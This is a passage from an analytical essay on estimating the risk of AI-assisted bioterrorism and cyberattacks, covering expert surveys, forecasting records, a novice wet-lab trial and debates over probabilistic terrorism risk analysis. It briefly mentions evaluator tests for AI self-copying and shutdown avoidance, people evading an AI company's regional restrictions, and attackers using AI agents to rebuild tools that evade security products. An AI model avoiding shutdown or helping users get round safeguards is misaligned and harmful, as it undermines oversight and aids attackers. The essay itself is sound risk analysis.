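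The studies' sponsors then asked for general rules. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out how to obtain and combine expert judgements so that the result includes both the uncertainty in each input and the disagreement among experts. The sponsors specified that different organisations applying the method independently should get comparable results. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that many earthquake studies used the guidance over the next 15 years.

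PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that in 2012, after four years of work, EPRI, the Department of Energy and the regulator replaced the rival 1980s models of earthquake sources with a joint one. A joint model has advantages for a regulator, but it removes the comparison between rival models that exposed the problem.

### Forecasters and experts on AI

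The closest such comparison for AI concerns extinction, not misuse. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the eleven "concerned" participants were specialists. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how much forecasters usually differ.

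At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%, a 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, a difference of about 170-fold. The gap had closed by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. Even these figures may overstate the effect of discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

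Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Near-term events won't settle it either. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether evaluators would report by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

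Much of the 250-fold disagreement about this century was about timing. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptics gave a median of 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

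*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger survey, does cover misuse. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% if nobody took new precautions, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%.

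That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how widely opinions varied. It would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. The actual spread of opinion must be far wider. Between 34 and 163 experts answered for each risk, and an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one expert's answer and the average) of about 18 points with 34 experts and about 40 with 163. A typical answer was therefore about as far from the average as the average was from zero.

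Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The headline finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe uses averages, as does MIT FutureTech's online chart of the results. A policymaker who saw only the averages would not learn how divided the panel was.

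Even experts who gave the same number may have meant different things, as in SaferAI's ransomware study. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or damage to democracy on the scale of a civilisation. The category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from national weapons programmes to lone attackers. An answer of 20% could therefore refer to an expensive computer virus or to a plague. Saeri and colleagues note the same problem in comparing their results with forecasting tournaments, which gave 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, or 60 to 2,100 times lower than 21%. One of the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap reflects disagreement.

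The experts also did not produce a clear ranking. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When the experts could name three top concerns from the full list, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer.

### Arbitrary numbers or useful disagreement

Sceptics can fairly object that readers nearly always see only one such estimate. A planner, for example, gets one consultant's report. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. So the range in a report can be a poor guide to what another team would have estimated. Even Righetti's seventyfold range for the baseline, which looks cautious, is narrower than the differences between the ammonia plant teams' estimates for several kinds of equipment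 that fail often enough for engineers to keep records.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the spread between estimates is itself informative, as it was in the dispute over laboratory-made influenza. If one team had assumed that a pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and another had assumed 8,000, and both had called a break "unlikely", nobody would have discovered the difference in their assumptions. The European teams also used words, and meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event".

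The defenders are right about that, but their argument supports making several estimates, and most decisions rely on only one. One team's estimate for a rare event could easily have been 100 times higher or lower if another team had produced it. A second estimate makes the first much more useful, provided both teams publish their inputs.

The usefulness of comparing estimates depends on why they differ. Shared facts brought the pipe estimates at the ammonia plant together, and better handling of expert judgements did the same for the earthquake estimates. Guesses about badly connected flanges stayed far apart, as did the forecasters' expectations about the pace of change. AI misuse models contain both kinds of input. Teams could agree on how many people have a biology doctorate by consulting the same statistics, but they will probably stay far apart on how many people would try to start an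 epidemic. SaferAI's ransomware experts similarly differed most over quantities such as the number of attackers.

### A blind comparison for AI misuse

Nobody seems to have had separate teams build their own models of the same AI misuse scenario. Righetti's reviewers worked from his draft, and SaferAI's experts filled in a model that others had designed, so neither exercise shows what people would have produced independently.

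Organisers would first have to define the event precisely enough that two teams couldn't interpret it differently. For an epidemic, that means specifying the number of deaths, the period, who counts as an attacker, which AI system is available, and what safeguards it has. Lauridsen and colleagues say the main practical lesson of their project is the need for a common understanding of such assumptions. A short discussion before the work starts, limited to definitions, would be less trouble than finding out afterwards that teams had meant different things by "catastrophic".

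Each team would then build its own model and submit its estimate, range and inputs before seeing anyone else's. The organisers should recruit teams with different backgrounds and give at least two of them the same method. Otherwise, no one could tell whether the estimates differed because of the methods or the people. Published figures such as 0.15% a year could still anchor the teams, so they should at least declare which estimates they had seen.

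A second round with shared inputs, as at the ammonia plant, would show how much of the gap came from facts and how much from the models. Teams should also report the risk with and without AI separately, because they might agree on the ratio between the two while differing 100-fold on the baseline. Equally wide disagreement about the ratio would be a strong reason not to use such models to judge new AI systems. The organisers should check how often one team's best estimate falls inside another team's 90% range. If it rarely does, the ranges are too narrow, whoever is right about the risk.

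Ransomware would be an easier first subject than an epidemic, because the teams could publish more of their reasoning without helping an attacker. The European organisers kept the plant's identity secret and didn't publish the teams' reports. A comparison on bioterrorism could work the same way, though outsiders would then have to trust the organisers' account of why the teams differed.

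## Whether the estimates are accurate where they can be checked

Even if separate teams agreed on the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, they could all be wrong, and it would take centuries of epidemic records to tell. Researchers can check some of the inputs to the estimates much sooner, and also how well the same kinds of people forecast other things.

### Centuries of watching

Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. An epidemic in a given year is ten times as likely if the first analyst is right, so a year with one multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by ten. A year without one multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1% by only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009.

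On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from different years adds up. To favour the right answer by 20 to 1 takes a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that by the average evidence from one year gives the typical wait:

If 1% is true: 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.0141 a year, so about 213 years

If 0.1% is true: 0.001 × ln(1 ÷ 10) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0067 a year, so about 445 years

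In the second case, 331 consecutive years without an epidemic would be enough. But even if the risk is only 0.1% a year, there is a 28% chance of an epidemic in that time, and each epidemic adds about 254 years to the time needed. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries, which few people would expect of AI.

Engineers face the same problem when they try to prove that software is safe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

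The epidemic estimates are far less extreme than that. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year is about 1.7 in 10 million per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate reliability". If we could observe 10,000 copies of the world, we would expect to see the first epidemic in about 24 days, but we can observe only one world.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend. To reach the target, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. AI companies also improve their safeguards by repairing the holes that testers find. Finding fewer holes each month is encouraging, but it can't establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is tiny.

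In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper on the same difficulty. They had concluded then that testing, repair records, backup systems and good engineering practice, even combined, often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some critical systems needed. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had become whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that checked the results.

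Littlewood and Strigini defend putting probabilities on software failure, though some engineers concluded from this kind of work that nobody should. If a calculation ends with little confidence in a system, they consider that "a benefit, not a defect" of using probability. They also deny that their work set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, below which no claim is credible. The limit depends on what evidence people can collect about the particular system, so for AI misuse it matters which parts of a model anyone can observe.

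### What forecasting records cover

On ordinary political questions, precise probabilities contain information. From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which volunteers forecast events such as elections and changes of leadership. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to test the complaint by Kent's "poets" that exact odds add only bogus precision. Rounding the forecasts into the broad categories that phrases like "likely" stand for consistently made them less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

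This result may not hold for epidemics, because the Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, barely changes with errors about rare events. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 85% and a forecaster rounds it to 70%, the error adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the average score. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%, the error adds 0.009², or about 0.00008. The second forecast is too high by a factor of ten, but it adds almost 280 times less to the score than the first.

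A forecaster could therefore be very bad at distinguishing 0.1% from 1% and still finish near the top of a tournament. So Friedman's result is a good reason to write "35%" instead of "unlikely" on a question about an election, but a much weaker reason to trust the difference between 0.15% and 0.3% a year.

Experts' past forecasts of terrorism are closer to AI misuse. In 2005, US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 national security specialists about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The survey put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world at up to 70% over ten years. For a nuclear attack alone, the average answer was 29%.

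Over the next ten years, there were no attacks with nuclear weapons or radiological "dirty bombs", and no major biological attacks. But insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs, and the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in 2013. Whether the 70% forecast came true therefore depends on whether a government's use of chemical weapons in a civil war counts.

The absence of a nuclear attack in the forecast decade is only weak evidence that the experts overestimated the risk, though some critics cite the survey as proof that experts exaggerate. A decade without an attack has a 71% chance if the experts were right and a 99% chance if the true risk was 1%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by only 1.4 to 1. Even two such decades in a row would have a 50% chance at the experts' rate.

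### A prediction that failed within months

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey is easier to check, because its participants made predictions about AI as well as epidemics. Of the 46 specialists, 78% had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the specialists' median estimate of the risk of a major epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in some of the thirteen scenarios about AI's abilities, and that the 22 generalists gave similar answers.

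The organisers also asked about safeguards, using a related scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The specialists' median estimate for this scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models hard to trick into giving forbidden help and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two measures together would undo about nine-tenths of the increase.

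Nobody can check those probabilities yet, but participants also predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most of them, though they knew the subject well, said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered and at least five years earlier than most had predicted. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which was another of the listed abilities.

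Matching the virologists was also one of the conditions that raised the specialists' estimate to 1.5%. Taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should have risen fivefold from 0.3% as soon as o3 passed the test. But when the institute asked 77 people a slightly broader question some months later, the median was again 0.3%.

The two panels may have differed, and people may have decided that the test mattered less than they had thought. That change of mind would be reasonable, since a model can answer questions about experiments without being much help to someone carrying them out. But it would mean that the 1.5% was a poor guide even to what experts would believe once the condition was met.

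### The laboratory trial

The best direct check on an input is the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. Of these, 77 could use the latest language models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks, which involved growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

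Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Most forecasters had expected something quite different. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before they knew the results:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
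|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the samples were small and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, their two medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists were therefore closer on the relative effect of AI, even though they were badly wrong about the baseline.

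The result doesn't rule out that the language models helped. The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results suggested that the models did help. Participants with language models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on the three core tasks 1.3-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

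Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed an elevenfold rise for science and engineering graduates in his AI scenario. If the rise is instead 1.3-fold and everything else stays at the baseline, the annual risk of an epidemic increases from 0.17% to 0.19%. With 2.35, the top of the interval, it increases to 0.23%. This calculation is rough because the trial's participants worked on separate, simplified tasks and didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

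The trial doesn't refute his estimate of 1% a year, which applied only if AI raised graduates' success by ten percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −10 to +7 points, so mid-2025 models had probably not met that condition, at least on these tasks.

Later models might help novices more. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at the research groups SecureBio and RAND to re-examine the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which starts with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials,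 and in their last attempt, only 29 used an approach that could have worked.

Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what the original count implied, though they may have been more able than average. The language models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Novices may still fail with accurate guidance, but it removes one of the reasons they failed in 2025.

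Laboratory evidence will keep lagging behind the models. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one trial author reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. The trial covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

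### A small change of mind

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

There is a good argument for responding so little to a result far below what most of them had predicted. The question covered laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes as well as lone attackers, and whether chatbots help novices has little to do with either of the first two. If those two causes made up two-thirds of the original 0.3%, learning that AI gave novices no help at all should have lowered the estimate only to 0.2%. Even among lone attackers, trained biologists account for about 70% of the baseline risk in Righetti's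 model.

The median forecaster can't rely on another possible defence, which is that the trial tested 2025 models whereas the question was about 2028. Parry and colleagues report that, after seeing the results, the group expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters who expect such slow progress should treat the 2025 result as a good guide to 2028.

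The forecasters' median answers were also inconsistent with each other. When the organisers asked them to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. But before the real trial, the median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed with AI, and the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. A forecaster who gave all these median answers would have been inconsistent by about a factor of two.

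Medians from different questions don't have to match, since each may come from a different person. But the baseline was 0.3% in both of the institute's surveys, whatever the respondents expected of AI. Some respondents may have given a figure that sounded suitably small, and raised it when a question described something alarming.

The 15 people who had forecast the trial best had the least reason to be surprised by its results, yet their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than in the whole group. With so few people, this could be chance. They may also have been reacting to other people's estimates, because the organisers showed everyone the group's forecasts along with the trial results.

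For the same reason, the narrower range of answers in the second survey is hard to interpret. The middle half of the estimates initially ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial results and seeing each other's forecasts both helped to build consensus, but nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out. The organisers could have found out by showing half the group only the trial results.

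So the size of the change is defensible, but the starting level is less so. The trial gave forecasters good information about one input, but it couldn't establish whether the outbreak risk before the change was 0.3% or 0.03%.

### What records of misuse can test

Different kinds of evidence bear on different inputs to Righetti's model:

| Input | Evidence that could correct it |
|---|---|
| People with the training | Education statistics |
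| Share who could make the virus | Laboratory trials |
| Share who would get past other obstacles | Records of past plots, and tests of suppliers' screening |
| Share who would try | Police records, and AI companies' records of misuse |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | No safe experiment |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics |

The share who would try has the weakest support of the six, and AI companies have only recently begun to publish anything about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, several with links to state programmes, evaded the company's regional restrictions and used its Claude models for biology that could also support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial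 states and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked researchers' determination to use its models.

These cases don't fit the usual scenario of a novice using a chatbot. Righetti's model excludes anyone who takes orders from a state, so the cases can't confirm or refute his figures. But they suggest that a model limited to lone attackers leaves out some of the people AI companies should worry about.

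The cases are a poor sample, though. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it could only find people its systems had flagged. One of the services it investigated sent refused requests to a competitor's model, so no single company sees everything. Investigators often can't tell what a user intends, even with the full conversation, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

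For cybercrime there are many more incidents, and some are relevant to SaferAI's cyberattack models. The language model SaferAI used there in place of experts had predicted that clumsy AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. But Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its hacking tools automatically whenever security products detected them. In another case, a criminal broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

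These cases are evidence against the idea that AI mainly hinders skilled attackers, at least with the models of 2026. They also suggest that one attacker can now handle more victims. But nobody knows how many victims the same people would have reached without AI, because a list of incidents, unlike a laboratory trial, has no control group.

National totals are even harder to use. The number of newly recorded software flaws can rise because defenders are using AI to look for them, and attackers never exploit most flaws, so the count doesn't directly measure any of the four factors in SaferAI's formula. Total losses are closer to what the models estimate, but a single very large theft can dominate a year's total, and a rise could come from more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate or richer victims. To test the models, researchers would need separate figures for each of the four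 factors, for each type of attack.

A count of serious attempts would be more useful for epidemics too. The central values in Righetti's main table imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide before AI help. His appendix gives a much lower rate for science and engineering graduates. Using that rate, and cutting the rate for other adults by the same proportion, gives about 0.13 attempts a year.

Suppose AI companies could recognise half of all such attempts and reported every one they recognised. The chance of two years without a report would then be 7% if the main table is right and 88% if the appendix is right, so two years without a report would favour the appendix by about 12 to 1. This test would take far less time than the centuries needed to test the headline probability, but companies would have to report how many serious attempts they found, how many users they checked and how many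 cases they think they missed. Anthropic's five chosen examples don't include those figures.

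## Whether probability can describe an attacker who adapts

A published count of serious attempts would help to test Righetti's model, but it would only describe how people behaved under that year's safeguards. If an AI company then blocked the most common approach, some attackers might give up and others might switch approaches, and the old count wouldn't show how many did each. Engineers rarely have this problem, because equipment doesn't respond to a risk assessment, and strengthening one pump doesn't make another fail instead. Some risk analysts conclude that methods developed for reactors are wrong for terrorism, and they argued this at length about an American assessment of bioterrorism.

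### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS finished its first assessment in 2006, citing the successor to Rasmussen's reactor study as a basis for its method. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the analysts built an event tree with 17 stages for each of 28 biological agents. Some stages represented attackers' choices, such as the type of target, and others represented the chance that the authorities would intervene.

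Experts gave probabilities for all of these, including the attackers' choices. A computer drew values from the experts' ranges to make 500 versions of each tree and multiplied the probabilities along every path. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios.

The main product was a ranking of the agents by expected deaths, but the analysts had divided every figure by an undisclosed constant so that the averages added up to 1. A reader could learn that one agent accounted for, for example, a fifth of the total risk, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or 10,000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the department's process took little account of what was known about adversaries' intentions and did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats.

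DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the assessment, and in its 2008 report the council advised DHS not to base decisions on the results until it had corrected the faults. The reviewers found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity. Their most basic objection was that experts had given probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by five of the reviewers (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), illustrates this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

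That argument is weak as it stands, because almost any specific plot is unlikely beforehand, and thousands of unlikely plots can still add up to a large risk. The better argument is that attackers choose with the defences and the likely damage in mind, so their choices may change when the defences do.

DHS (2008) rejected most of the criticism in a reply to a draft of the report. It said that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results. A simpler analysis the department had run in parallel confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. DHS also said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities.

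An expert can estimate the probability of each choice an attacker might make against the defences that exist now. But if the department wanted to know how many lives a new vaccine would save, it would have to ask the experts again, because attackers who heard about the vaccine might choose a different agent. The analyst therefore needs a probability for each choice *given each defence* that the government is considering.

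### Making the attacker's choice a result

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends adding models that calculate what an attacker would do. In one of them, analysts keep a simplified tree but assume that the attacker chooses the option with the highest expected damage at each decision, instead of assigning probabilities to the options.

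Another model has three moves. The defender makes large, visible investments *d*. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*. The defender then limits the damage with whatever response *m* those investments allow. The defender wants the investments that achieve

min over *d* of { max over *a* of [ damage(*d*, *a*) − max over *m* of mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*) ] }

The analyst finds the worst attack that each set of defences leaves open, then picks the set whose worst attack does the least harm.

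An example with invented numbers shows why this can change the decision. An attacker can strike port A or port B, and a successful attack on either would kill 1,000 people. The attacker has a 30% chance of success at A and a 60% chance at B, so B is the more likely target. The defender can spend the whole budget on B or split it between the two ports.

| Defence | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Expected deaths if the attacker stays with B | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the easier port |
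|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 600 | 600 |
| Everything on B | 30% | 10% | 100 | 300 |
| Split | 20% | 20% | 200 | 200 |

An analyst who assumes the attacker will always choose B will recommend spending the whole budget on defending it and will expect 100 deaths. The attacker then moves to A, and the expected toll is 300. Splitting the budget between A and B would have kept it to 200. Defending B still halved the original toll, so displacement reduces the benefit of a defence but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

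DHS objected that such models give attackers too much credit. Even after a decade of sophisticated modelling, its own analysts couldn't always predict what a biological attack would do. It said attackers act on what they expect to happen, and it had no data on those expectations. The reviewers' partial answer was that attackers with some other aim will do no more damage than the model assumes. The result is therefore an upper limit on the damage, but preparing for that limit can lead to more deaths if the attacker has a different aim. If the attacker in the example cared only about B, perhaps for its symbolic value, splitting the money would lead to 100 additional deaths.

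The reviewers also wanted the decision tree to leave out how often terrorists attack. Without that stage, the tree can still help a government decide where to spend money, so it is an alternative to the department's ranking. But it can't give the chance of an attack this year, so it can't replace a figure like Righetti's 0.15%, which depends on how many people try.

### When the attacker knows more

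Brown and Cox, two members of the National Research Council committee, later argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that probabilities can mislead even if attackers never see the defences or the risk assessment. They imagine an attacker with two possible plans. Everyone agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. Success with either would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

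The obvious forecast, that the attacker will choose B, changes if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker otherwise falls back on A. The probabilities of attack are then 60% for B and 40% for A, though the defender has learned nothing new. Preparing for B alone would save an expected 540,000 lives, and preparing for both would save 576,000.

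The table gives the remaining expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker can learn. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work and does not attack if neither would.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack by A | Chance of attack by B | Deaths if the defender prepares for B | Deaths if the defender prepares for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
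| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because it is the only one in which there may be no attack. They are right about the number of attacks but not about deaths. With no defences, the expected death toll is 600,000 if the attacker learns nothing and 720,000 if the attacker can check both plans. An attacker who makes fewer attempts can still be more dangerous if the abandoned attempts would have failed anyway.

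Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. In another of their examples, the defender sees only the top row of this table:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack A looks four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but only because elite attackers nearly always used it. B works about twice as often as A for both elite and ordinary attackers. If the defender strengthens defences against A and pushes everyone towards B, each group's success rate could roughly double. AI companies that compile records of misuse could make the same mistake if they don't separate skilled users from beginners.

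Publishing an estimate can also change what it describes. Brown and Cox imagine a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads it might skip the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail, which makes the third attack the most likely. A different attacker might trust the ranking and use whichever attack is listed first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

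### Whose uncertainty the number describes

Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and four colleagues, who in 2010 had defended using probability to assess terrorism risk. One of the four, Steve Bennett, had managed the DHS assessment, so both sides were partly defending their own earlier work. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for natural hazards as well as for terrorism. In a later letter, Ezell and a co-author added that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account.

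Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. That is correct, but an analyst doesn't need to know what the attacker knows in order to give a probability. The analyst can average over the possibilities:

P(attack by B) = Σ P(attack by B | attacker knows *k*) × P(attacker knows *k*)

The 60% and 40% in their example come from this kind of calculation. The defender never learns whether B will work, but knows that the attacker will find out. So the example is a strong objection to analysts who forget that attackers do research, but a much weaker one to probability itself. Brown and Cox say that analysts can and should model what an attacker might learn.

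The remaining disagreement is over what to do when the defender doesn't know what research is possible. In the first two rows of the table about plans A and B, someone willing to use probabilities would ask how likely it is that the attacker can check B. If that chance is above 62.5%, preparing for both plans saves more lives on average; otherwise, preparing for B alone is better. Brown and Cox would avoid the question by choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which means preparing for both. If there is only a 10% chance that the attacker can check B, their choice leads to about 50,000 more expected deaths than preparing for B alone (122,000 instead of 72,000).

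They distrust the 10% for a practical reason. Citing research on political forecasting, they write that experts predict adversaries' behaviour slightly worse than random guessing would. This claim seems too sweeping, since the forecasts in the later US intelligence tournament were informative, but most of its questions weren't about people hiding their plans.

Defenders of probability can also point out that game models need numbers. Analysts have to estimate the damage from every combination of attack and defence, and decide what the attacker wants. In one of the methods the National Research Council describes, they generate many random versions of these figures and count how often each choice turns out best. In another approach, adversarial risk analysis, they put probabilities on the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and calculate the attack from those. Both methods still rely on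 judgements about what attackers want and know, but analysts don't have to make them again each time the defences change.

Aven and Renn (2009), in *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, had already taken a position between the two sides. They discuss risks, mainly terrorism, that combine large consequences with deep uncertainty or with disagreement about what the evidence means. They would keep quantitative assessment but add scenarios and a qualitative account of the uncertainties that probabilities and expected values leave out. On this view, a probability of attack can describe the defender's uncertainty, as long as nobody mistakes it for a property of the attacker. This is a reasonable answer to the philosophical question, but it isn't enough for a defender to decide which port to protect.

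### Two calculations of nuclear terrorism

Estimates of the chance that terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Two well-known calculations multiply the chances of getting through a series of steps, such as acquiring nuclear material, building a weapon and delivering it. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, used illustrative inputs that gave a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed twenty barriers a group would have to overcome. If the group had a 50% chance at each, its overall chance would be about one in a million. Mueller thought one in three was more realistic, which lowers the overall chance to about one in 3.5 billion.

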